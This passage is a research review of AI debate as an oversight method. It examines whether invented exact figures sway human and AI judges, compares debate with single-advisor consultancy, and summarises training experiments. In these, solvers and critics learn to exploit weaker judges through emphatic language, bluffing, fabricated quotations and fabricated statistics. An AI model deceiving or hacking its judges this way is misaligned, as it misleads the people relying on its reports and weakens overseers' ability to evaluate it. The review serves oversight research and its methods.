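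Other figures in the paper suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. The two pairs of stories were about equally hard for people who read them in full on the puzzle website. Of the guilty votes for either the culprit or the rival, the culprit received 84% and 53% in the stories where the true accusation came first in the debates, and 58% and 86% in the other two. The AI models read the same plain debates as the human judges and sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speaker's written case had been clearly stronger, the models would probably have chosen it more often, unless they have a bias toward the second speaker.

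Other work has found an advantage for speaking second. Carro and colleagues cite such a result as their reason for having both debaters write at the same time. They also ran every debate with the order of the arguments swapped. Experiments on numerical precision will need the same precaution, because an order effect could hide the effect of an extra decimal place or be mistaken for it.

### The nearest evidence on numbers

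No published experiment appears to have varied the precision of figures in an AI debate and measured the effect on verdicts. The closest evidence comes from AI models that compare two separate answers to a question without a debate.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested what they call concreteness bias on 362 pairs of answers for which human raters had already chosen the better one. They added specific details, such as numerical values and complex terminology, to the worse answer and removed such details from the better one. Among the pairs an AI judge had originally decided correctly, they counted how often it switched to the worse answer.

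The results varied widely between models. Kimi-K2-Instruct switched in 1.4% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.7%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, switched in 45.5%. Auto-J-13B, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate answers, switched in 75.1%. Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose models were usually more robust than models fine-tuned for judging. Capable AI judges may therefore be fairly resistant to superficial detail, at least when they can work out for themselves which answer is better. A judge without access to the hospital records can't work out whether "37.4%" is correct.

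This test mixes numbers with terminology, so it can't show how much the numbers contributed. It also added detail only to the worse answer. Some of the switches may come from judges who found the two answers hard to tell apart and would have changed their minds after any rewrite.

*BiasScope* (2026) presents an automated way to find biases in AI judges. It reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tended to prefer answers that looked more precise or detailed over simpler correct ones, even when the precision was wrong.

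Some debate experiments encourage debaters to cite figures. The instructions to debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) rank "specific statistics" among the strongest kinds of evidence, along with named examples and verifiable cases with dates or numbers. A judge who applied that ranking without checking the statistics would reward a debater for saying "37.4%" even if nobody had measured it.

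### A direct test of precision

An experimenter could adapt the method of Liu and colleagues and change only the figures. The test could reuse the readmissions debate, with no records for the judge to check. In the plain version, A says that readmissions fell by 40% and B says 25%. One altered version changes only A's figure, to 40.3%, and another changes only B's, to 25.3%.

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, people usually understand round numbers (multiples of five) as approximate and other numbers as precise. In a test that compares round and exact figures, the round version can therefore leave out the word "about", which would also change how confident the speaker sounds. Half of the exact figures should be just above the round one and half just below it (40.3% and 39.7% for 40%), so that greater precision does not also mean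 a larger or smaller claim.

Three features of the detective study would have to change. The debater on the wrong side would need to be free to cite a false figure, since invented precision is the main worry. The experiment would need dozens of questions instead of four, with the higher figure correct in half of them and each question run in both speaking orders. The researchers would also need to keep debates in which precision did not sway an AI judge, because discarding them would exaggerate the average effect.

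The main comparison is between the share of judges who choose the correct side when only that side is exact (p₁) and the share who do so when only the wrong side is exact (p₂). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judges needed for each version:

judges per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. When judges are fairly evenly split, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for each version, and the formula becomes 3.92 / (p₁ − p₂)². If precision added 8.6 points for whichever side used it, the gap between the versions would be 17.2 points, and the test would need 3.92 / 0.172², or about 133 judges per version. Liu and colleagues had roughly 74 judges per device, split between the two directions. That is about 37 per version, little more than a quarter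 of the number needed.

Precision may well have a smaller effect than the devices already tested, since it did so little in the largest anchoring experiment. If it shifted verdicts by 4 percentage points, the gap between versions would be 8 points, and detecting it would require about 610 judges per version. Carro and colleagues planned their trial to detect a medium-sized effect with as few as 20 people in each group. An experiment that small would almost certainly miss an 8-point gap, which is about a third the size of a medium effect.

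To test whether precision helps a wrong debater as much as a right one, researchers would have to compare each altered version with the plain one. The gaps would then be half as large, so they would need four times as many judges for each version.

| Shift to detect | Correct side exact against wrong side exact | Each of those against the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 points | 133 per version, 266 in total | about 530 per version, 1,590 in total |
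| 4 points | about 610 per version, 1,230 in total | about 2,450 per version, 7,350 in total |

Liu and colleagues paid each judge at most $5. At that rate, paying judges would cost about $6,000 for the two-version test for a 4-point shift, and about $37,000 for the three-version test. Asking judges to estimate the fall before and after the debate would add little to the cost and might reveal an effect too small to change many verdicts. In another set of debates, the opponent could reply to the exact figure, for instance by asking where the extra 0.3% came from.

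## Does an opposing debater cancel the pull of a number?

An opposing debater can cancel the pull of an exact figure by giving an equally exact one, or outweigh it by showing that the figure is wrong. In consultancy, a single advisor argues unopposed, so nobody does either. Trials with human judges suggest that debate protects people from wrong answers better than consultancy does, but none of those trials varied the precision of the figures. We can only infer that this protection extends to numbers, and whether it does depends on what the honest debater is able to say.

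### A simple model

Suppose a judge weighs the arguments and also leans towards whichever side is more exact:

log-odds of choosing the true side = E + w(T − F)

E is the strength of the evidence for the true side, as the judge sees it. T is 1 if the true side uses exact figures and 0 if it doesn't, F is the same for the false side, and w is the weight the judge gives to exactness. If the judge would be right 60% of the time without the cue, E is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A weight of 0.35 then gives these results:

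| Who uses exact figures | Log-odds for the true side | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side, or both | 0.41 | 60% |
| Only the true side | 0.76 | 68% |
| Only the false side | 0.06 | 51% |

Nobody has measured w for exact figures. The value 0.35 comes from Liu and colleagues, who found an average shift of 8.6 percentage points for rhetorical devices, none of which involved numbers. Near an even split, a change of 0.35 in log-odds moves a verdict by about that much. The value of w for exact figures could be much smaller.

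In consultancy only one side speaks, so nothing offsets the cue. A consultant who gives exact numbers raises the judge's accuracy to 68% when defending the true answer and lowers it to 51% when defending the false one. If a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, accuracy averages 59.7%, almost the same as without the cue. But the judge agrees with the consultant more often, with the rate rising from 50% to 58%.

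An honest debater can't always match an opponent's precision. If debater B has the hospital records, B can answer "37.4%" with "26.0%", and neither side gains an advantage from precision. But if the evidence supports nothing narrower than "between 20% and 30%", B must either accept the disadvantage or overstate the evidence, while an opponent willing to invent a decimal can still give a precise figure. On this model, false precision does the most harm when the honest answer is uncertain.

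B can also respond by raising E. To offset a weight of 0.35, B needs evidence that is about 1.4 times as likely if B is right as if A is right (e^0.35 ≈ 1.42). That is weak evidence, so almost any check the judge can follow should be enough.

If the judge splits the difference between the two figures, B can lose even when its figure is as precise as A's. The midpoint of 37.4% and 26.0% is 31.7%, which is above the 30% threshold, so A would win even though B's figure is exactly right. A's advantage in this case comes from how extreme its figure is, which the cue term leaves out.

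### Debate against a single advisor

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultant over three rounds. It could cite web sources, but the judges couldn't open them.

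Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The consultancy average combines a large rise and a large fall, which appear when the sessions are grouped by the answer the consultant defended.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant defending the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defending the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
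| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

A lone consultant moved accuracy by 22 to 24 points, whether it defended the right answer or the wrong one. We can replace the cue in the model with a single term, the consultant's pull, that covers everything that makes a judge follow the consultant. This pull is about 1.08 in log-odds, three times the weight borrowed for the example. Without it, judges would have been right about 64% of the time, hardly better than before they heard any advice. If an opponent had only cancelled the pull, accuracy after debate should also have been near 64%. It was 70%, which suggests that the exchange also helped judges somewhat in telling which side was right.

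The pull of 1.08 reflects the combined effect of the consultant's arguments, citations, fluency and any exact figures. Rahman and colleagues had AI models classify the persuasion strategies and found that debaters and consultants relied mostly on conflicting evidence. The classification did not count figures, so how much of the pull came from numbers is unknown.

Differences between the judges may also explain part of debate's advantage. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had practice. Starting accuracy was about the same in both formats, but skill at weighing arguments would show only after the judges had seen some. Debate's lead in final accuracy was just 4.7 points among sceptical judges, which could easily be chance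 (p = 0.2), compared with 15.2 points among the others.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, where lower is better. It worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which judges heard a single advisor. A judge who claimed no knowledge and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

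A further test used claims about climate change, with AI models as the only judges. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer again lowered accuracy sharply, while accuracy was steadier under debate. Of the claims, 146 were true and 37 false, so a judge could have scored about 80% by calling every claim true.

Debate also helped human judges in the trial by Carro and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. The 92 judges in the debate group improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant rise (p = 0.028), while the 80 who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

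The improvement was large partly because the starting point was low. Judges who replaced their first answers with coin tosses would have risen from 41.3% to 50% correct, which is more than half of the gain. On final answers alone, debate led consultancy by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The trial supports debate over consultancy, but it can't establish how large the advantage is.

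Carro and colleagues, however, found that the effect of debate varied among AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A strong case for the wrong answer may hurt the weakest judges more than a strong case for the right answer helps them.

Kenton and colleagues warn that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as both human trials did, makes consultancy a weak baseline. When they let the AI choose its answer instead, adding an opponent made AI judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This is consistent with opposition offsetting a general pull towards whoever is speaking. The AI chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Where only the AI had read the source article, judges were more accurate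 overall with a lone consultant than with two opposing debaters. Weakening the pull of an advisor who is usually right lowers accuracy somewhat, even though judges catch more errors.

### When opposition helps

Early trials suggest that debate helps most when debaters can show the judge something the judge couldn't otherwise see. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about short stories and to rebut each other's arguments. Judges had up to five minutes with the story and could see selected excerpts. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that was not significant. They were more often confidently wrong when they had read the arguments, unless the scoring strongly encouraged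 them to abstain when unsure.

A year later, in the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story. They were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% of the time after human consultancies (p = 0.04). Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, which were usually more accurate after a debate than when answering alone if only the debaters had the source article. Results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

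The advantage also depended on how well the advisor could lie. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. In that study, AI debate did no better than AI consultancy (78% against 80%). Later models are much more persuasive, so an opponent probably matters more now than it did in 2023.

The judge in the readmissions dispute has no records and so most needs the debaters' evidence. But that evidence helps only if the judge can trust it, as judges could trust the quotations in the trial by Michael and colleagues.

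### A second voice or a rebuttal?

The cue cancels if the judge hears an equally exact case from the other side, even if the two sides never answer each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared independently written cases with debate on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges averaged 57.0% accuracy after reading the independent cases and 49.2% after a debate. Picking one of the two answers at random would have given 50%, so debating seems to have obscured whatever the separate cases revealed. A somewhat stronger judge did better with debate, which suggests that the weak judges couldn't follow it.

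Accuracy was highest, at 62.1%, when the two models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. They nearly always agreed in the end, sometimes on the wrong answer, and the judge almost always accepted their consensus. If both models had settled on a figure such as "37.4%", neither would have disputed it.

Other evidence suggests that one well-aimed criticism accounts for most of the benefit of an opposing debater. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format in which one model proposes an answer and a critic reviews it and may agree or disagree. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, and the judges were weaker AI models that could see the problem and the answer. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies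 wrong ones. Compared with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

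One round may still not be enough to deal with a false figure. Elasky and colleagues' critic had read the answer before writing its first message, so that message was already a rebuttal. When both debaters open at the same time, as in the human trials, B cannot respond to "37.4%" until the second round. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the first round.

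### Opponents make mistakes too

An objection to a figure deserves weight only if critics rarely object to correct figures. Elasky and colleagues found that critics disagreed with a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates about logic puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of debates about code. They call these objections fabricated, although some were probably honest errors.

Those rates are shares of all debates. A judge who has heard an objection needs to know what share of objections are mistaken and what share of wrong answers draw no objection. Both can be calculated from the same counts.

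| Critic and task | Objections that targeted a correct answer | Wrong answers the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 15% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 33% | 37% |

Between about one in seven and one in three of the objections about code were wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest that this is because a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who isn't running it, while a false rule for a logic puzzle soon conflicts with the worked examples. A claim about unpublished hospital records is more like a claim about code, since the judge has nothing to test it against.

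The critics also accepted many wrong answers, mostly by adopting the proposer's framing. A debater with an assigned side can't accept the opponent's conclusion, but could still overlook a false figure that supports it.

Some of the mistaken objections were highly specific. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right solution to one puzzle, then rejected a matching answer because "Position 6 contains the value 7", when the value there was 6. In a programming task, Qwen3.5-122B traced a correct program but left out one update, and reported that the program gave −1 instead of 3. Both critics repeated their claims after the proposer corrected them. An opponent can therefore introduce false precision as well as expose it. In the model, this makes F equal to 1 for a side that was supposed to be checking.

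A correct objection can also fail. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of their own work, describes a program that gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which it wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

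Without a critic, 67% to 82% of that judge's correct verdicts involved independent checking, compared with 16% to 31% when a critic was present. An AI model classified the verdicts and no person verified its classifications, but the drop is large. Adding an opponent could therefore make some judges rely more on what the debaters say, including how exact they sound.

### Why a false figure can survive

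Debater B may be unable to check the figure. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, both debaters could use only what the model already knew. Such a debater can say that "37.4%" has no source, but can't say what the right number is. Access to sources doesn't solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues deliberately supplied misinformation pages along with factual ones, so a false claim could come with a real citation. If the judge can't open the pages, a rebuttal only gives the judge a second citation that conflicts with the first.

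An opponent's silence can make a false number more persuasive. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters quoted less of the story per round than consultants did, and suggested that judges trust a claim more when an opponent has failed to refute it. This is sensible if the opponent could have refuted it. But if B lacks the records to check a figure A invented, B's silence makes the figure more credible even though nobody has tested it. Judges might then find it more convincing than the same figure from a consultant.

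Length limits also constrain the opposing debater, because rebutting a number can take more words than stating it. "Readmissions fell by 37.4% across 64 hospitals and 11,820 patients" is ten words long. A proper answer might be 27: "The hospitals' own records show 1,000 readmissions before the treatment and 740 after, a fall of 26%. Debater A's figure counts only the hospitals that did best." In a 100-word turn, A could make ten such claims and B could answer only three. The human debaters in the 2023 trial already used 88% of the characters available to them.

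Even skilled debaters sometimes leave out evidence or fail to answer an opponent. Michael and colleagues reviewed the two dozen debates that judges had got wrong and found that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% and had not responded to the opponent in 21%. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. Michael and colleagues attributed only two of the errors to rhetoric and style. That is mildly reassuring, but the influence of an exact figure would be hard to spot in a transcript, and Liu and colleagues found that most judges could not identify which side had used a device on them.

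Finally, B may strengthen the anchor by attacking it. Saying "It was not 37.4%" repeats the number to the judge, and in the river experiment by Röseler and colleagues, knowing that a number was too high did not stop it from raising estimates. No debate trial has tested whether a rebuttal that repeats a figure works less well than one that leaves it out, though this would be easy to test. Until one does, B is probably safer starting with the records and the 26% they show, and mentioning A's figure only as much as the judge needs to see what is wrong with it.

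## What happens when models are trained to convince a judge?

A judge's slight preference for exact figures might change the verdict in a single debate. When a model is trained by reinforcement learning to convince that judge, the preference can also make the model use exact figures more often.

Suppose a debater gives an invented exact figure in 5% of its arguments, and that these win 58% of the time while its other arguments win 50%. If each round of training reproduces arguments in proportion to how often they win, then:

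odds of an invented figure after n rounds = (5/95) × (58/50)ⁿ

The share of arguments with an invented figure grows to 19% after 10 rounds, 51% after 20 and 95% after 40. If the advantage is one percentage point instead of eight, reaching 95% takes about 300 rounds, so a smaller bias only delays the increase. Real training algorithms are more complicated than this calculation, which also assumes that the opponent never exposes the invention and that the judge never learns.

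### A solver and a weaker judge

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to convince a fixed judge, one that did not learn during the experiment, to see how the model would exploit it and whether a critic would prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers to monitor the runs, but included them in the training in only one comparison run.

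In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the solver lost.

A rising reward could mean that the solver is getting better at mathematics or that it is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly, about 0 when they are no better than chance, and −1 when they are always wrong:

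MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves all 75 but rejects only 15 of the 25 wrong answers. The approval rate is 85% and the MCC is 0.73. If the solver then becomes more convincing and the judge rejects only 5 of them, approval rises to 95% and the MCC falls to 0.40, although the solver still gets 75 right.

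In the real baseline, too, reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, reward rose less, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without the correct answers would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

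Late in training, the baseline solver relied on authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts and commentary that presented its work as already approved. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A preference for exact figures would be this kind of weakness, since a debater can add a decimal place to almost any claim about a quantity.

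### How the critic won

The critic also hacked the judge in preliminary runs without a length limit. Its objections grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and training remained stable under all three. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and emphatic, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

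Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a word limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Instructions did little to restrain the critic. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under a different prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Telling debaters not to invent figures may therefore fail if inventing them helps win debates.

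The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, including made-up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge achieved with a critic and no reply, but the replies also became more emphatic and accusatory.

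The researchers can tolerate a dishonest critic because they plan to use only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the pressure makes the solver's answers more accurate. But the critic could still mislead a hospital manager who reads the whole exchange before deciding about the readmissions treatment.

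The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They froze the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic became reasonably good at saying whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when trained to bring the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Whatever the cause, the result is a warning for anyone who assumes that truth is easier to defend than a lie, because the critic had trouble convincing the judge of truths it could learn to recognise.

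### Better answers from worse verdicts

A concurrent experiment by Wells and others (2026) used a similar design and got a more troubling result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training.

A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates, because training responds to the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If spurious objections cut the judge's approval of right answers to 40%, and the judge approves 20% of wrong ones, right answers are still rewarded more often. Similarly, training with numerical disputes might improve answers even as the figures that debaters use to attack each other become less reliable.

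Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models than Wells and others did, and updated all of the model's weights. Wells and others trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that could already solve most of the problems they gave it. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which left it room to improve.

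Problem difficulty may explain part of the contrast. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most one debate in ten, so most of the reward available to it comes from attacking correct work. Kenton and colleagues' solver was initially wrong on more than a third of problems, so its critic had many real errors to find. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying difficulty alone, and the word limits could matter as much.

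In earlier work, Arnesen and others (2024) trained debaters through self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other and the model learns from the results. The questions were about long texts and had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. The main finding is in the paper's title, *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, and it shows that learning to win doesn't have to make judges worse. However, the study measured how well judges choose between assigned answers, while Kenton and colleagues measured whether the trained model itself gives better answers.

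### When the judges are people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They used automatic substitutes for human ratings as the training rewards. People then judged the results, with three minutes per reading question and ten per program.

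Training made the models' outputs look better without making them much more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. In a second version of the reading experiment, with a reward based on general user preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

These results are weaker than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by researchers who tried to build on the work, found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to determine the right answer in about 86–88% of the reading examples. The reward model, which scored the arguments, was not given the passage. When the critics fixed these problems in the version with the general reward and switched to a newer model, accuracy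 rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not retrain the other versions or repeat the human evaluations.

The critique makes the original experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but it is still a useful guide to some debates. A reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a judge without access to the hospital records. Neither can reward accuracy directly, so both have to reward arguments that sound accurate.

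### What AI judges reward

Most debate training will use AI judges, because people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of arguments. Several studies show that these judges respond to confidence, authority and plausible explanations, though none isolates the effect of an exact figure.

The closest evidence concerns confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on answers with random confidence scores attached. When two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. Models trained with RLHF also rated their own confidence mostly near the top of the scale, while their pre-RLHF versions gave more varied ratings. Calibration improved when the reward was corrected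 so that high confidence increased it only for good answers, which suggests that the reward models' bias was part of the cause of the overconfidence.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedging but showed no preference for emphasis. Training on these rewards would favour "readmissions fell by 37.4%" over both "may have fallen" and "certainly fell". If so, an invented figure would earn the most reward when stated plainly, which is also when it is least conspicuous.

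AI judges are also more lenient when an answer comes with an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to assess answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 29.7% of those with a plain one. Openly persuasive explanations were no more effective than plain ones, and an information-dense style had about the same effect as the others. The judges also accepted more right answers when they saw explanations, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Where judges are more lenient, the effect should largely cancel out in a debate, since both sides explain their answers.

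A judge that can investigate can still be misled. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task, such as a database migration. The judges also saw a false note that attributed a verdict to an expert. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. It had more influence when its wording was more decisive and when it claimed a more credible source. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. These results are for notes that came from outside the work under review. The notes had roughly half as much effect when they appeared within it.

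### Numeric anchoring in AI judges

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score influences an AI judge. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge also saw an attempt number, a previous score, and a label saying that the text was a revision. The researchers chose the previous score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

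Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when shown this information. Their average drops ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The ratings from the eighth model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed.

The size of the number seems to have mattered little, even though the effect looks like anchoring. The researchers examined the probabilities behind some of the ratings and found that adding the information shifted them markedly, while changing the score within the failing range made comparatively little further difference. The judges may have been reacting to being told that the text had already failed. The study can't separate the effect of the score from that of the labels around it, and it didn't compare round scores with precise ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite earlier work by Lou and Sun and by Huang and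 others that found anchoring in language models' numerical estimates. Making such estimates is closer to what a judge does when estimating how far readmissions fell, but this work isn't evidence about precision either.

### Do trained models start inventing figures?

None of these studies counted how many figures models used before and after training, but Wen and colleagues describe a trained model that supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also fabricated evidence before training, but according to Wen and colleagues, people found the later fabrications more convincing.

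In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In one example, the models wrote posts about a bombing that had killed at least 78 people, according to the source article. The untrained model gave no death toll, one trained version correctly said "at least 78", and another said 80. In a sales example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of, one trained version praised its "high-quality materials", and the other said it was silicone, a claim that was not in the product description.

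In both examples, training for approval led to more specific claims, some of them false. But the examples are only illustrations, and the invented death toll was rounder than the true one. In the wider results, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0–4.8% for one model, depending on the training method, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5–6.6% for the other.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues can't settle whether training models to convince a judge makes them use misleadingly specific numbers, because exact answers are normal in mathematics and don't make a solver look better informed. The critic models invented quotations to fool a weak judge, and some that the researchers had told to mislead invented arithmetic errors. The paper does not report that false statistics or unnecessary decimals became more common.

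The claim that debate training will teach models to use invented or over-precise figures is therefore a prediction. It holds only if the judge favours such figures even when they are false, and the opponent can't expose them often enough to remove the advantage of using them. In the training experiments, models found and exploited other biases in their judges, and in the political persuasion experiments, models made more false claims where they were most persuasive. In the readmissions dispute, the prediction is most likely to hold if neither the judge nor debater B has the hospital records, because A then risks little by saying "37.4%".

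## Which rules on debaters' figures reduce the problem?

Rules can make an exact figure harder to invent, penalize errors in it more heavily, or make it less noticeable to the judge. The word limits that kept debate training stable apply to all text, but five other rules deal more directly with figures or the claims behind them. No study appears to have tested any of the five directly by having some debaters use exact figures and others round ones. The support for each comes from mathematics or from evidence about something similar.

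| Rule | Evidence so far | Tested on numeric claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks what debaters cite | Trials with human and AI judges | Not separately: the trials used quotations and mixed factual claims |
| Debaters give ranges, and auditors score them | A mathematical result, and experiments on trust in ranges | Only for readers' trust, not in debate |
| Software rounds every figure | None from debate | No, this is a proposal |
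| Debaters bet on probabilities | A proof and one small training experiment | No |
| A person makes repeated small checks | A proof and worked examples | No, and no people took part |

### Checking what debaters cite

Software that has access to the source can stop debaters from inventing evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. A program checked each quotation against the story, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

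Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. To test the effect of quotations, the researchers ran some debates and consultancies without them, using GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in every role, and the judge became less accurate in both formats. It was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, so the debaters' own words evidently helped the wrong side.

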